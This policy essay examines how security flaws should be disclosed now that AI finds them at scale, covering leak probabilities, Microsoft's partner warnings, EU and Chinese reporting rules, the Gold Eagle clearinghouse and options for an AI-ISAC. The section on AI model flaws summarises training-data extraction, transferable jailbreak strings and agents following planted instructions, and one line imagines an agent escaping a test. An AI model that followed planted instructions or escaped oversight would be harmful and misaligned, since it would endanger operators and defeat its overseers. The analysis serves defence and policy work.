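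After a fix is released, attackers can compare the old program with the new one to find the weakness. A utility that can update its controllers only during a planned shutdown stays exposed until then. Advice on how to manage without a fix also reveals something about the weakness. If a centre tells its members to block outside requests to the login page, an attacker who sees the notice will look for the weakness there first.

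### The arithmetic of a leak

Suppose a centre sends the researcher's report to n recipients before the fix is ready, and each of them leaks it with probability p, independently of the others. They all keep the secret with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Even if each recipient has only a 0.1% chance (p) of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 5% with 50 recipients, 18% with 200 and over 99% with 5,000 (roughly the membership of FS-ISAC). A centre that wanted to keep the risk below 10% could tell at most 105 recipients.

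Whether an early warning is worth that risk depends on how many organisations it protects and on how likely attackers are to find the flaw anyway. Suppose 10,000 utilities run the pump program. A utility that gets the warning can protect itself completely, and attackers who learn of the flaw before the fix break into all the others. If q is the chance that attackers find the flaw by themselves, and the warning protects m utilities, the expected number of victims is:

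(10,000 − m) × [1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The table gives the results for p = 0.1%, rounded to the nearest ten. In the fourth column, the centre warns 50 security companies, each of which protects 100 utilities through its products.

| Chance that attackers find the flaw anyway | Nobody warned | 50 utilities warned | 50 security companies warned | 5,000 utilities warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 670 | 340 | 4,970 |
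| 50% | 5,000 | 5,220 | 2,620 | 4,980 |
| 90% | 9,000 | 9,000 | 4,520 | 5,000 |

If attackers have a 2% chance of finding the flaw on their own, silence is best, because a warning to 5,000 utilities would almost certainly leak and leave the other 5,000 exposed. At 50%, the broad warning and silence lead to about the same expected losses, and at 90% the broad warning saves about 4,000 more utilities than silence. Warning 50 utilities never helps much, because they are a small part of the industry. Warning 50 security companies is better than silence once the chance of attackers finding the flaw exceeds about 4.7%.

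Before AI models could search for flaws, q was probably close to that figure or below it. The RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) estimated that outsiders find 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated that 15 to 20% of flaws are discovered by two or more people within a year. Over 90 days, these rates come to between 1% and 5%. Both studies could count only known discoveries, so the true rates may have been higher.

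AI raises q, since an attacker can set a model to search the same program the researcher searched. In August, OpenAI, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell AI or security products and so gain from urgency, but the ARTEX attacks began that month. If q has risen from 2% to 50%, secrecy protects far fewer utilities than it did.

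The formula favours telling everybody because it assumes that every utility that is warned will be protected. In practice, a town with no IT staff may not act on a warning. If only 40% of the 10,000 utilities acted on a public warning, the other 6,000 would face attackers who certainly knew of the flaw, which is worse than silence unless q is above 60%. The formula also ignores time, although a leak on the last day before a fix does less harm than one on the first. It doesn't account for flaws that have no workaround, where early notice only causes worry, or for the chance that a recipient helps the maker find a fix sooner.

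Some recipients are also more likely to leak than others. If each of 50 recipients has a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 5%. If one of them instead has a 20% chance, the group's risk rises to 24%. A centre can therefore reduce this risk more by excluding one unreliable recipient than by halving the group.

### Microsoft's early warnings and China's rule

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) works in much the way the fourth column describes. It gives security companies details of flaws shortly before Microsoft's monthly update, so that their products can block attacks from the day the update is released.

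In July 2025, attackers broke into many organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Their victims included the US agency that looks after nuclear weapons. A timeline from Breached.company, a security news site, shows that Microsoft sent its last notices to partners on 7 July, the day of the first known attempts to use the flaws, and released its first fixes on 8 July. Those fixes were incomplete, and customers did not get full ones until 21 July.

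The timing suggests that a partner leaked the details but doesn't prove it. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin that May, so people outside the programme also knew of the problem. Windows Central dates the first attacks to 24 June, before the July notices. It also says Microsoft "evidently found some" leaks, whereas Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports only that the company had investigated whether there was a leak. Microsoft had earlier reasons for suspicion. In 2012 it blamed a Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement, and in 2021 it suspected at least two Chinese companies after attacks on its email servers.

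Microsoft then limited what it gives partners in countries where the law makes them report vulnerabilities to the government. Under Microsoft's current rules, these partners receive general information, but no proof of concept, six hours before the monthly update. Other partners get 24 hours' notice, and experienced ones that share their own threat data get five days. A small invited group helps test the guidance before it goes out. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu remain on Microsoft's list of partners.

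Under China's rule, which took effect in September 2021, a company must report a vulnerability in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Researchers need the ministry's agreement to publish details before a fix is available, and may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand*, traced how such reports can reach the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service that the United States accuses of hacking.

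The ministry also expects early reports of flaws in foreign products. In late 2021, engineers at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a vast number of programs, and told the volunteers who maintain it. Coordinated disclosure calls for this, but the ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly told the government about the flaw.

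A p of 0.1% makes little sense for a partner under such a duty. The partner may be almost certain to report the weakness to the state, and it is unknown whether officials then pass it to hackers. Microsoft's restriction removes that risk without accusing any one company, but Chinese hospitals and factories that use Microsoft's software now get weaker protection. An AI centre would face the same problem with members that do business in China. It could copy Microsoft's requirement that applicants reveal any obligation to report vulnerabilities to others.

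### The EU's 24-hour reports

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers of software and connected devices to tell governments when they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their products, even if no fix exists. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go through a single platform to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them to its counterparts in other affected countries.

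Dozens of security specialists objected to an earlier draft in an open letter in 2023. They feared that government agencies would build up a list of unfixed flaws, which spies could steal or the agencies could use. If each of 27 national teams had a 0.1% chance of leaking a given report, the chance of at least one leak would be under 3%, but at 1% each it would be 24%. This calculation leaves out the risk of a theft from the shared platform, which could expose many reports at once.

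The EU's rule is easier to defend than China's because it covers only flaws that attackers already use. Silence about such a flaw mainly keeps it from people who aren't already exploiting it. The first report can also be brief, and a national team may delay passing it on if there are good security reasons. The Act also requires manufacturers to inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to reduce the risk, so a water utility does not have to wait for 27 governments to share the report with each other.

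### The dispute over AI-found weaknesses in cryptography

Coordinated disclosure depends on someone being able to write a fix within a few months. A weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, can take years to fix because the method itself has to be replaced in banks, browsers and pump controllers. Spies can also store encrypted messages today and read them once they can break the encryption.

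Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found such weaknesses in 2026 while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. According to the companies, the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. VandeHei reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that the developers have not broken encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

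On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, published advice that shows how a government can warn people without describing a flaw. As Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*, the NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to find and remove several encryption methods, some of them common on websites and in cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had weakened them. It recommended the post-quantum standards and suggested larger versions of older methods as a stopgap.

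OpenAI and Anthropic intend to move their systems to the new methods by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned. An executive order from June gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems and until 2035 to move the rest. A bank that cannot learn the details of the weaknesses could also reasonably follow the two companies' timetable, since they know those details.

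The dispute concerns the research more than the announcement. The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to leave the research to small teams that coordinate closely with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the developers had paused. But The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026), citing a Reuters report of 6 December, states that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all stopped at the NSA's request. The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause. Reuters also learned that the NSA was considering a right to see important findings first and security clearances for people who do this work.

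*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slower research. Goldwasser, who won computing's Turing Award for work on cryptography, argues that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few AI companies. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts would also give them less reason to trust it. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her article in their statement. All three have a commercial interest because the two companies want to continue testing their models and Goldwasser co-founded a business that sells encryption products.

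The NSA also has a reasonable case. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials fear China could steal the findings. Copying a method is much quicker than discovering it, and since replacement takes years, delaying a rival by even one year would be valuable. A pause limits what could be stolen in future, but it doesn't remove the developers' existing findings, and it may leave defenders unaware of further weaknesses.

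The balance depends on how soon others would make the same discoveries. Two American companies succeeded within months of each other, which suggests a third could follow, though it is unclear from their statement whether they found the same weaknesses. A late start mostly harms defenders, who have years of replacement work ahead. That favours continuing the research under tight security and telling everyone early which methods to replace.

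Secrecy already harms those outside the group. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained that he had to make decisions based on "whisper networks". According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the government promised infrastructure companies the information they need in a joint statement, without giving a timetable or naming the affected methods.

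Even a careful group may leak details. In November, Anthropic privately showed outside cryptographers and the government separate findings about the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who said he had been briefed, posted a digital fingerprint of the main paper's title on 29 November. A fingerprint hides a text only if nobody can guess it, and by the next morning somebody had worked out the title, according to a timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the blogger thezvi. Anthropic published the papers that evening. A review group of more than 20 cryptographers found that the attack fell far short of breaking the current standards, and a critic accused Anthropic of causing needless panic by keeping the papers secret for weeks.

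Anthropic had been more open about a case in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The attack reduced the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next day. No working system used HAWK, so publication gave attackers nothing to break into and kept others from adopting a weak method.

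### Flaws in AI models

Developers can seldom remove a flaw in an AI model completely. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. A developer can block requests of that form, but the model still contains the data, and a different request may extract it.

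A partial fix may do little against a persistent attacker. Suppose new training cuts the success rate of a hidden instruction from 30% to 3%. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts still has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). This makes it hard to decide when the developer has fixed the flaw well enough for the researcher to publish.

An attack that works on one company's model may also work on other companies' models. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used freely available models to compute strings of characters that made those models answer dangerous requests. The strings also worked on Google's PaLM-2 in 66% of tests and on Anthropic's Claude in 2%. A researcher who tells only one developer may therefore leave the customers of several others exposed. Telling ten developers is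 fairly safe, since the chance of a leak is about 1% if each developer has a 0.1% chance of leaking the details. However, no developer can update the copies of a downloadable model that users already have.

Microsoft withholds the proof of concept from some partners because a written description of a software flaw is harder to use in an attack. For a flaw in an AI model, the description may be all an attacker needs. Anyone who reads that a certain maintenance agent follows instructions in pump manuals can write such instructions in a few minutes. Descriptions of ordinary software flaws are also becoming easier to exploit, since AI models can now turn them into working code.

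Some flaws in AI products fit the usual procedure. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers before anyone published details of it, and an AI agent's owner can often remove a risky permission without waiting for the developer.

Longpre and colleagues (2025) proposed three changes in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* to help outsiders report flaws. Researchers would use a standard form. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of problems and promise not to punish people who test in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to every developer whose model might have the same flaw. The SAFE proposal would add confidential reports and reusable tests.

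These are proposals, and practice has been uneven. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. In a US government exercise in October 2024, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems, but the government never released the report. People familiar with it attributed this to politics rather than security, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. Some of the systems' makers had staff at the event, but other companies whose models might share the weaknesses could not check them against the report.

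Deadlines for disclosing AI flaws could depend on what each group needs to do. Developers would immediately get the exact prompt that triggers the flaw. Soon afterwards, organisations that use the model would learn which permissions to restrict and get a harmless test for the flaw. The researcher could publish the general method after both groups had had time to act, but withhold any wording that still works. Other researchers would then be unable to check the result fully, and developers would have an incentive to keep asking for more time.

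### Four ways to share less, and what they cost

A centre could share details with only a few organisations in an inner tier. Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives partners access to AI that finds software flaws, has grown to about 200 organisations, including NATO and ENISA. If each had a 0.1% chance of leaking a detail that all of them received, the chance of at least one leak would be 18%. The organisations in such tiers tend to be large. To join MAPP, for example, a company must sell security products and write its own protections, so a water utility cannot qualify. The utility benefits only if it buys a partner's product, and a town with an old pump controller may have no device that can run one.

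Another way is to delay the details. In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing which product has a flaw and when the disclosure deadline expires, about a week after reporting the flaw to the product's maker. A utility can then plan for an update, and attackers learn only which program to search. That information was of little use to attackers when a search took an expert several months, but it is more useful to someone with a capable AI model. Delay also prevents defenders from checking whether an intruder has already used the flaw, because they don't know what traces to look for.

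Centres can also share a defensive rule without the exploit, the working method of attack. The rule might be a mail filter, a blocked address or an instruction to replace an encryption method. This suits small operators best, since they can follow the rule without understanding the flaw. But a skilled attacker may be able to work out the flaw from the rule. Operators may also ignore an instruction that comes without reasons, especially if it means stopping a pump or buying new equipment. A centre could make them more likely to comply by stating how urgent the change is and what might break, neither of which reveals the flaw.

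Officials can explain more in classified briefings, including who might attack, but these briefings require secure rooms and attendees with security clearances. CISA stopped sharing classified indicators with infrastructure companies in 2024 because of the cost. A town of 5,000 people probably has nobody with a clearance to send to a briefing. A large bank can send a cleared executive to Washington, but that executive may not repeat the details to the technician who has to change the settings.

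Sector centres could reduce small operators' disadvantage by joining the inner tier on their behalf. WaterISAC would count as one recipient, with a 0.1% chance of leaking, and could prepare a rule and a plain explanation for thousands of utilities while the maker worked on the fix. When the maker released the fix, the centre could call the towns that run the affected pump program instead of waiting for them to read a notice. Its analysts would first need the maker's permission to use the details this way, and some towns would still have to wait for a contractor to install the update.

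## Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for flaws found by AI

WaterISAC could probably manage that work for one flaw in one pump program, but in 2026 AI models have found thousands of flaws, faster than people can fix them. The US government responded with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of these flaws, sorts them and tries to get the worst ones fixed first.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

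Most publicly known software flaws receive a number in a catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). It gained 48,196 entries in 2025, according to Cisco Talos' *Patch track repeat the 2025 CVE retrospective*. In 2026 it gained 100,000 in the first 322 days, or about 310 a day, up from 132 a day in 2025. The first 100,000 entries had taken 18 and a half years, according to the researcher Jerry Gamblin, quoted in The Blaze's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open to attack* (2026).

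Attackers use very few of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* counted 495 with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, or 1.4% of the total, down from 1.9% a year earlier. For flaws that people found with AI, the share was 1.3% (14 of 1,061). A smaller share of a much larger total can still mean more attacks, and some break-ins aren't discovered for months. At 1.4%, this year's first 100,000 flaws would include about 1,400 that attackers use. IT departments could ignore the rest if they knew which flaws those were, but nobody can reliably pick them out in advance.

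Finding flaws has also become cheap. In October OpenAI used an unreleased model to search for flaws in the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the model produced 948 working ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a machine, at about $1,279 each.

Repairs are much slower, as Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software shows. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* gives these figures for 2 November 2026:

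| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings, including those not yet in the ledger | 37,966 |
| Entries in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Not yet reported to the software's maintainers | 193 |
| Reported, with no fix recorded | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 217 |

Maintainers, many of them volunteers, had fixed about 4% of the 5,083 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November, while its findings grew by nearly 12,000.

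The true number of repairs is probably higher. The ledger omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Other fixes may be missing because Anthropic did not update the ledger from May to early September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

Anthropic has a backlog too. By 8 October its staff had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities.

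### The order and the launch

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is to coordinate who scans which software, find and validate flaws, and set priorities for fixing them and distributing the patches. Participation is voluntary for AI companies and infrastructure operators.

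The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, and promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". It said the clearinghouse had already begun receiving and ranking flaws.

The Treasury manages Gold Eagle with help from CISA and the Defense Department. It has this role partly because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, Anthropic's model with strong hacking skills. The White House thanked open-source groups and infrastructure companies for building the system, without naming them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes Anthropic as an expected participant. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that an official told reporters Gold Eagle would use Mythos to look for flaws.

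Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the platform that receives reports. The institute depends on federal money, and the Defense Department sponsors it. The law firm K&L Gates explains on Mondaq that such institutes must stay free of conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies. A software maker can therefore show the institute an unfixed flaw with less fear that a rival will profit.

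### The route of one flaw

The login flaw in the pump program might come from a free component that many other products also contain. A bank that uses the same component might find the flaw with its AI scanner.

The bank submits a report to Gold Eagle, which takes in AI-generated reports in bulk. Gold Eagle's software and staff check that the flaw is real, then look for earlier reports of it, since a hospital, for example, may have already reported it. Duplicates are common, making up more than a fifth of the entries in Anthropic's ledger. If three participants find a flaw independently, attackers can probably find it too, so Gold Eagle should count the duplicates before merging them.

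The next step is to rank the flaws. CISA and Carnegie Mellon already use a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, in which analysts answer questions, such as whether attackers are using a flaw, to reach a decision instead of a score. At the launch, the government did not explain how Gold Eagle would set priorities.

If the report qualifies for coordinated disclosure, it becomes a case in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment) is a web platform, run by Carnegie Mellon since 2020, where the people who find a flaw can discuss it privately with makers and coordinators. The coordinators bring in the component's maintainers and the companies that build it into their products, including the maker of the pump program. If a maker does not respond, CISA may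 publish the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact it, even if no patch exists.

Because the order gives the NSA a say in the clearinghouse, a company might worry that the government would keep a useful flaw secret for its own spying. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* addresses part of this worry by stating that reports CISA collects under its disclosure policy do not go to the interagency panel that decides whether to keep flaws secret. It is unclear whether this promise covers reports that stay in Gold Eagle and never reach VINCE.

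The maintainers then write a patch, which the pump program's maker adds to its product and tests. Gold Eagle is supposed to help distribute the patch and tell operators how urgent it is. The water utility still has to install it, perhaps during the next planned shutdown.

### The slowest steps

Repair and distribution appear to have been the slowest part of this route in 2026. Two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, caused alarm worldwide in October. One dated back to a 2024 security audit, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). PHP's small security team could not agree on a fix because some options might have broken existing programs, and the work stalled repeatedly over months.

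The final release also went badly. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that details leaked two days early and one company released its patch ahead of time, so PHP rushed out its fix on 21 October. Within hours, attackers were trying to use the flaws. Customers of shared web hosts had to wait for their provider, and older versions of PHP got no official fix. Three weeks later there were only a handful of confirmed break-ins, partly because the attack was harder to carry out on a live website than in a demonstration.

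Even a simple repair can take weeks to reach users. Hackaday describes a severe Linux flaw with a four-line fix. Linux's developers released the fix in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat, which supply versions of Linux to many businesses, were still working on theirs on 31 October.

Operators have good reason not to install every patch at once. In November, a run of outages hit Microsoft's customers, banks and more than 18,000 flights. Security experts told Reuters that hurried patching had probably caused them, according to Cybernews' *White House cybersecurity chief “fired” following tech outage chaos*. Intelligence officials attributed the outages to maintenance and technical changes, which is consistent with that explanation.

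A rough calculation suggests that a clearinghouse could save maintainers more time by supplying patches than by checking reports. Suppose a maintainer receives 34 reports, of which 15 are real. Checking a report takes one hour and fixing a real flaw takes ten, so the batch takes 184 hours. If Gold Eagle removed the false reports and confirmed the others, the maintainer would save 34 hours, less than a fifth of the total. If Gold Eagle also supplied finished patches that took three hours each to review, the batch would take the maintainer 45 hours.

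The larger saving is possible in principle. A White House official said engineers from government and industry would help fix flaws as well as rank them, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. But the government has not said how many engineers there are, and Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. An extra patch also would not have settled the argument among PHP's developers, who already had several options and feared choosing the wrong one. Gold Eagle could suggest a temporary defence for the utility to use until the shutdown.

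### Staff, trust and legal exposure

A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive found many specialists doubtful. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in. He said Congress had already given CISA the job of warning people about vulnerabilities, and that the government should rebuild the agency's staff and relationships. Industry had also set up three projects of its own: Akrites at the Linux Foundation, Athena at the software company Chainguard, and Lightwell at IBM and Red Hat.

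Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerabilities, thinks the promise to coordinate scanning is too broad, because researchers outside Gold Eagle will continue to scan whatever they like and report directly to maintainers. She also doubts that Carnegie Mellon's coordination centre has enough analysts. If it doesn't, reports could wait for weeks or months.

Their workload may soon grow. From January 2027, Anthropic will give makers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws, and will aim to call in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply instead of 30, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

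Banks also have reason to hesitate because submitting flaws could expose them to regulators or lawsuits, according to a cybersecurity lawyer cited in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026). A submission shows when the bank knew of a flaw, so if an intruder uses it a month later, customers' lawyers will ask what the bank did in the meantime. The bank would also be sending its report to its own regulator's department, since the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is part of the Treasury. FS-ISAC keeps regulators out of its members' channels to avoid this problem.

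In an article on Mondaq, Wiley, another law firm, advises companies to consult lawyers if they are unsure whether the 2015 Act covers everything they do with Gold Eagle. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that Congress should add protections for companies that report their own vulnerabilities.

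A central store of unfixed flaws would also be a valuable target for attackers. In July, officials were still working on a way to distribute details of the flaws without leaks. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reported that an intruder got into part of the systems of the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau in November. Nothing suggests that this break-in touched Gold Eagle, but it shows that attackers can get into the Treasury, which manages Gold Eagle.

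The strongest case for Gold Eagle is that it could reduce duplicated work and help set priorities. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost about $1.2 million. If five participants planned the same search, four could instead spend that money on software nobody has examined. Some repetition is still worthwhile, because different models find different flaws. Moussouris accepts that participants would waste less effort. She also thinks a clearinghouse that removed false and duplicate reports and sent fixes to everyone affected would have "real value if it is executed well".

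The government also knows things about attackers that maintainers do not, such as which industries a foreign intelligence service is targeting. That knowledge could help a volunteer maintainer decide which of 15 flaws to fix first. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, expects towns and other small operators that cannot search for flaws themselves to benefit most.

In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris objects that a hospital, a bank and a federal agency will not always need the same patches first. The clearinghouse could avoid much of this problem by telling everyone which flaws attackers are using and letting each organisation decide which patches to install first.

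Neither the Treasury nor CISA appears to have published any results by early December 2026. Outsiders do not know how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many described real flaws or whether any patch came out sooner because of it. Moussouris had urged the government to record repair times from the start. Without that record, it will be hard to tell whether any later improvement came from Gold Eagle or from AI tools that write patches faster.

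Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who presented Gold Eagle to reporters in July, lost his post in November after the outages. Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, replaced him, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

### Product flaws and attacks under way

Gold Eagle deals with flaws in products, whether or not anyone has exploited them, whereas an ISAC mainly tells its members about attacks. Wiley notes that a company with an active incident should still report it through the existing channels. The White House promised that Gold Eagle would send defenders "threat and remediation information", so it may also pass on some information about attackers, but CISA's description of the software covers only vulnerability reports.

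The water utility with the altered pump manual would therefore still call WaterISAC first. If its investigation later showed that the maintenance agent's software had a flaw of its own, such as a way to bypass the approval setting, the utility or the vendor could report that flaw to Gold Eagle. Once a patch was ready, WaterISAC could tell its members to install it.

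## Who should run an AI centre, and who should belong to it

WaterISAC can warn utilities about an altered manual, and Gold Eagle can take a report of a flaw in the maintenance agent's software. But if the same agent product also misbehaved at a bank and a hospital, three sector centres would each hold one odd report, and none would have a particular duty to compare it with the others. An AI-ISAC could take on that duty, but more than 16 months after the White House proposed one, the government has not announced who would run it or who could join.

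### The federal plan since July 2025

The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 proposed no increase in spending, as SC Media's *AI-powered cyber defenses for critical infrastructure advanced by Trump ‘action plan’* reported. DHS would have to pay for the centre from its existing budget or ask Congress for more money. In October 2025 a private organisation launched under the name AI-ISAC, so a hospital could now report to it thinking it had told the government.

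In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA described the federal plan as a memo with several options. He said officials were trying to find the right balance between government and industry leadership without copying something that companies already had, Nextgov reported. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Andersen hoped that a good design would leave the AI industry with no reason to create "a separate, parallel group" later. The industry already had such a group, because the leading developers had signed their own sharing agreement in March 2025.

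Other parts of the government have since taken on related work. The June executive order put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The task force's duties include coordinating the government's dealings with infrastructure providers and AI companies (CNN, *Trump announces leadership of AI task force*, 2026). CISA has done much of that work until now, but it had no visible part in the project, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026).

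The task force has 120 days to report to the president, so its findings are due in early 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter covers risks to finance, energy, transport and water, as well as whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. On 12 November the members discussed how to get infrastructure companies to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, and heard about progress on national standards for developers' incident reports. An AI-ISAC would depend on both, but CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* does not mention the centre.

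Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. An intelligence director can speed up the release of classified information but has few regular dealings with town water departments. CISA still has some role in AI security, since it helps manage Gold Eagle and the task force is supposed to work with DHS, CISA's parent department. In February, however, CISA was still trying to rebuild its depleted staff, and a new centre would draw on the same analysts as Gold Eagle and the mandatory incident reports that CISA expects to start receiving in 2027.

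### Four possible designs

DHS could lead the centre, as the Action Plan suggests. Companies could found a non-profit to run it, or the leading developers could extend their own forum. Each existing ISAC could also set up an AI desk, with a few specialists who handle AI cases for its sector.

| | DHS-led centre | Industry non-profit | Forum of frontier developers | AI desks in existing ISACs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
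| Trust | Neutral between competitors, but companies may fear regulation | Members write the rules; small firms may distrust large founders | Good among a few rivals; their customers have no say | Members already know the staff |
| Speed | Slow to set up; could alert every sector at once | Quicker to set up if the founders are few | Already running | Fast within a sector, slower between sectors |
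| Classified intelligence | Closest to the source, but members need clearances | Depends on what agencies choose to release | Depends on what agencies choose to release | Channels already exist |
| Funding | Congress | Members' dues | Developers | Existing income, plus the cost of specialists |
| Small operators | Could join free while federal money lasts | May be unable to pay | Not members | Covered if they belong to their sector's centre |

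A federal centre would have the advantage over the others that no competitor would control it. But AI developers have particular reasons to be careful about what they tell the government. Gold reported that by July the White House had restricted the release of new models through an export-control ban on Anthropic, which has since ended, and a request that OpenAI limit its latest model. A developer might fear similar treatment if it told a federal body that its agent had escaped from a test. Officials could reduce that fear by keeping the centre's staff separate from the people who decide on model releases, as NERC does with the E-ISAC and its enforcement staff.

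Having DHS run the centre also wouldn't guarantee access to classified information. CISA, which is part of DHS, stopped sharing classified indicators with infrastructure companies in 2024 because of the cost. Federal funding might not last either, as happened with the towns that lost their free membership of the MS-ISAC.

Companies can avoid depending on Congress by paying for a centre themselves. The telecommunications companies did so in May when they set up C2 ISAC as a non-profit, according to ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (2026). This would be harder for an AI centre because its members would differ so much in wealth. If it cost $5 million a year, ten developers could pay $500,000 each, or 5,000 utilities, banks and hospitals could pay $1,000 each. Collecting from ten developers would be far easier, but it would give them control of a body that is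 supposed to warn their customers.

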